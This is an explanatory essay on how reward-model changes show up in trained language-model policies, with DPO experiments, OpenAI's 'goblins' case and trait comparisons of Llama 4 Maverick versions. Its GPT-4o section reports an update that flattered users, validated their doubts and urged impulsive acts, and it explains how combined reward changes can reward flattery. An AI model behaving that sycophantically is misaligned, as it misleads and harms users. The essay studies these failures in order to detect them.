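LLaMA-2-7B-Chat wrote five responses to each of 60,000 prompts. A reward model picked the best and worst response to each prompt, and LLaMA-2-7B-Chat was then trained on these pairs with DPO. GPT-4o mini named the three most prominent differences between the chosen and rejected responses in 200 of the pairs. It did the same for 200 pairs of responses to new prompts, with one response from the model before training and the other from the model after training.

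If a policy learns what its training pairs contain, the two lists of differences should look alike. They were similar but far from identical. The KL divergence between them was 0.21 for attributes the policy should learn, such as helpfulness and truthfulness, and 0.13 for irrelevant ones, such as sarcasm and tone. A divergence of 0.21 is about the gap between a 50:50 split and an 80:20 one, and 0.13 is about the gap between 50:50 and 75:25.

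GPT-4o mini may tend to name helpfulness or clarity whatever it reads, which could explain some of the similarity. Comparing the training pairs with a policy trained on different data would show how much. These two figures also come from only one model and one dataset.

A better test comes from two other datasets in the paper, which have the same responses and differ only in their labels. Each pair has one response from Gemma-2-9B and one from Mistral-7B. In the first dataset, a reward model labeled the pairs and chose Gemma's response about 70% of the time. In the second, Gemma's response is always labeled as chosen because Gemma is the stronger model. The labels therefore differ on roughly 30% of pairs. The table shows what share of the named differences were improvements in a relevant attribute.

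| | Reward model chooses | Gemma always chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Training pairs | 39.9% | 36.3% |
| LLaMA-2 policy, after training compared with before | 28.7% | 18.8% |
| LLaMA-3.2 policy, after training compared with before | 34.2% | 23.3% |

The gap is 3.6 percentage points in the training data, which could easily be chance with 200 pairs, and about 10 points in the policies. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, the LLaMA-3.2 policy started with a win rate of 14.2% after controlling for length. It rose to 20.0% with the first set of labels and fell to 10.3% with the second.

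A small difference between two datasets can become a large one between the policies. This is probably because when Gemma's response is always preferred, any habit that separates Gemma from Mistral predicts the label, whether or not it makes a response better. One such habit was using more emojis, which Huang and Goyal also found in the trained policy. A developer who lists only the largest differences might miss a stylistic habit like this one.

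The paper's main proposal, DCRM, is a score that favours pairs whose responses differ greatly in reward but little in text. A dataset's average score correlated at 0.59 with how much a policy trained on it improved on AlpacaEval. This fits the Gemma result, because pairs with similar text contain fewer irrelevant differences for a policy to learn.

### When the policy never writes what the reward model overvalues

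Some differences between reward models have no effect on a policy. Suppose an attribute adds Δ to the reward of any response that has it. Under the formula from Rafailov and colleagues, the best policy multiplies the odds of the attribute by exp(Δ/β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. The effect therefore depends on how common the attribute was before training.

With β = 0.1, if 20% of responses contain a list and a list adds 0.2 to the reward, the share with lists rises to 65%. If one response in a billion has triple spaces and these add 1.0, the share with triple spaces rises to about one in 45,000. The reward difference for triple spaces is five times as large, but hardly any user would notice the effect. In practice the effect would be even smaller, because reinforcement learning can reward only responses that the policy produces during training, and the policy would probably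 never produce one with triple spaces.

In Lamparth and colleagues' classification, one possible outcome is a correction that changes the reward but not the policy. A developer can get an early indication of whether the policy will change by counting how often its current responses have the attribute. They can also run best-of-n sampling with the old and new reward models and check whether the new model selects responses with the attribute more often.

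### Goblins

An attribute that is merely uncommon can spread. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models came to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and OpenAI investigated its verbal habits. A safety researcher who had noticed the creatures asked for them to be included in the investigation. The word "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT, and "gremlin" 52% more common.

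The numbers seemed harmless until GPT-5.4, when mentions of the creatures increased again. This time OpenAI found that they clustered in "Nerdy", an optional personality whose prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so a mention was about 78 times as likely in a Nerdy response as in any other.

To find the cause, OpenAI took responses from reinforcement learning that contained either word and compared their rewards with those of other responses to the same task. One reward signal, built to encourage the Nerdy personality, stood out because it scored the responses with these words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the word, since a response that mentions a goblin is probably more playful in other ways too, and the signal was supposed to reward playfulness. Replacing "goblin"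 with a duller noun and scoring the response again would show whether the word itself mattered.

A description of how the old and new rewards differ would probably not have given an earlier warning. It would probably have mentioned that the new reward favours playful metaphors, which was the intention. A proposer would mention goblins only if several appeared in its sample. If the word appeared in one response in 10,000 before the change and 2.75 in 10,000 after it, a sample of 1,000 responses from each version would most likely contain none. Counting words over millions of responses would reveal the increase but not its cause.

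Even a description that mentioned goblins would have been wrong about where they would appear. The Nerdy reward applied only to responses written under the Nerdy prompt, so comparing rewards on other prompts would have found no difference. Yet as mentions of goblins became more common under the Nerdy prompt during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it.

OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which reinforcement learning made a model mention goblins and similar creatures more often, some of its responses became examples for later training, and the next model learned the habit from them. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. Its training examples contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and too many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. To catch this kind of spread, a developer has to compare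 the training examples used at each stage as well as the rewards.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt for Codex, its coding assistant, to suppress mentions of goblins.

### The GPT-4o update

The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 was a more serious case. OpenAI says the model not only flattered users but also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes involving memory, and fresher data. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy*, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they may have made the model more sycophantic.

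Two changes to a reward can have a combined effect that neither has alone. Suppose the main reward lowers a flattering response's score by 1.0. A new signal that adds 0.6 for flattery leaves a penalty of 0.4. A separate change to the training data halves the main penalty, to 0.5. Flattery still loses reward with either change alone, but gains 0.1 with both. Testing and describing the changes one at a time would reveal only a weaker penalty in each case, not that the combination rewards flattery. Detecting that requires comparing the complete old reward with the complete new one, on the data that each will use.

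*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a news article about the episode, reports that evaluations before the launch did not detect the problem. OpenAI had asked its testers to focus on tone and style, without specifically mentioning sycophancy, and some said the model seemed slightly "off". But in A/B tests, which give the old version to some users and the new one to others, people rated the new model well. OpenAI launched it, and users then complained.

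An open search might have turned "slightly off" into something more specific, such as "agrees with the user's premise more often", which would have been easy to test with questions that contain a false premise. People would still have had to decide whether the change was a fault, and the A/B test results were misleading. The usual preference pairs would also have missed some of the harm, because comparing two responses to a single message can't show how months of agreement affect a person. In its first explanation, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how users' interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

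### Comparing the trained models directly

An A/B test shows which version people prefer, but not how the versions differ. Findeis and colleagues describe these differences by applying their fixed list of traits to language models' responses. Their clearest example is Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025. A different, experimental version was competing on Chatbot Arena at about the same time, and some users noticed that the two behaved differently.

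The experimental version is no longer available, but the site published a collection of its responses. Findeis and colleagues gave the same prompts to the public version and had the verifier compare each pair of responses. Strength here is the share of pairs in which the experimental version shows more of a trait, minus the share in which the public version does.

| Trait | Strength |
|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.97 |
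| More bold and italics | 0.96 |
| More enthusiastic tone | 0.95 |
| More formal language | −0.37 |
| Follows the requested format more strictly | −0.14 |

A strength of 0.97 means that the experimental version was more verbose in at least 97% of pairs. Differences between two versions of one model are rarely this clear. The experimental version also had more of what the site's voters tend to choose, which is longer and more heavily formatted responses. This is consistent with Meta having tuned it for the site, but comparing responses can't establish how a model was trained.

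Checking the reward models and the policies for the same list of attributes would help a developer find the cause of a change. If the new reward model and the new policy both show more of an attribute, the reward is the likely cause. If only the policy does, as with confidence in the length experiment, the cause may be a correlated attribute, another training stage or a different set of prompts.

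Findeis and colleagues also followed the Claude, GPT and Gemini families over about a year, comparing each model's answers to 500 prompts with GPT-4o's. The models hardly differed in how much they raised ethical considerations, and they grew more alike in how often they complimented the user. Their use of bold and italics varied widely, even within a family. The GPT models changed more between versions than the Claude or Gemini models did.

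Using GPT-4o as a common reference makes it easy to add new models, but it can hide a difference between two of them. If an old and a new version both write longer answers than GPT-4o on nearly every prompt, each will have a verbosity strength close to 1, even if the new version's answers are twice as long as the old one's. For consecutive versions of one model, it is safer to compare their responses directly, as Findeis and colleagues did for Maverick.
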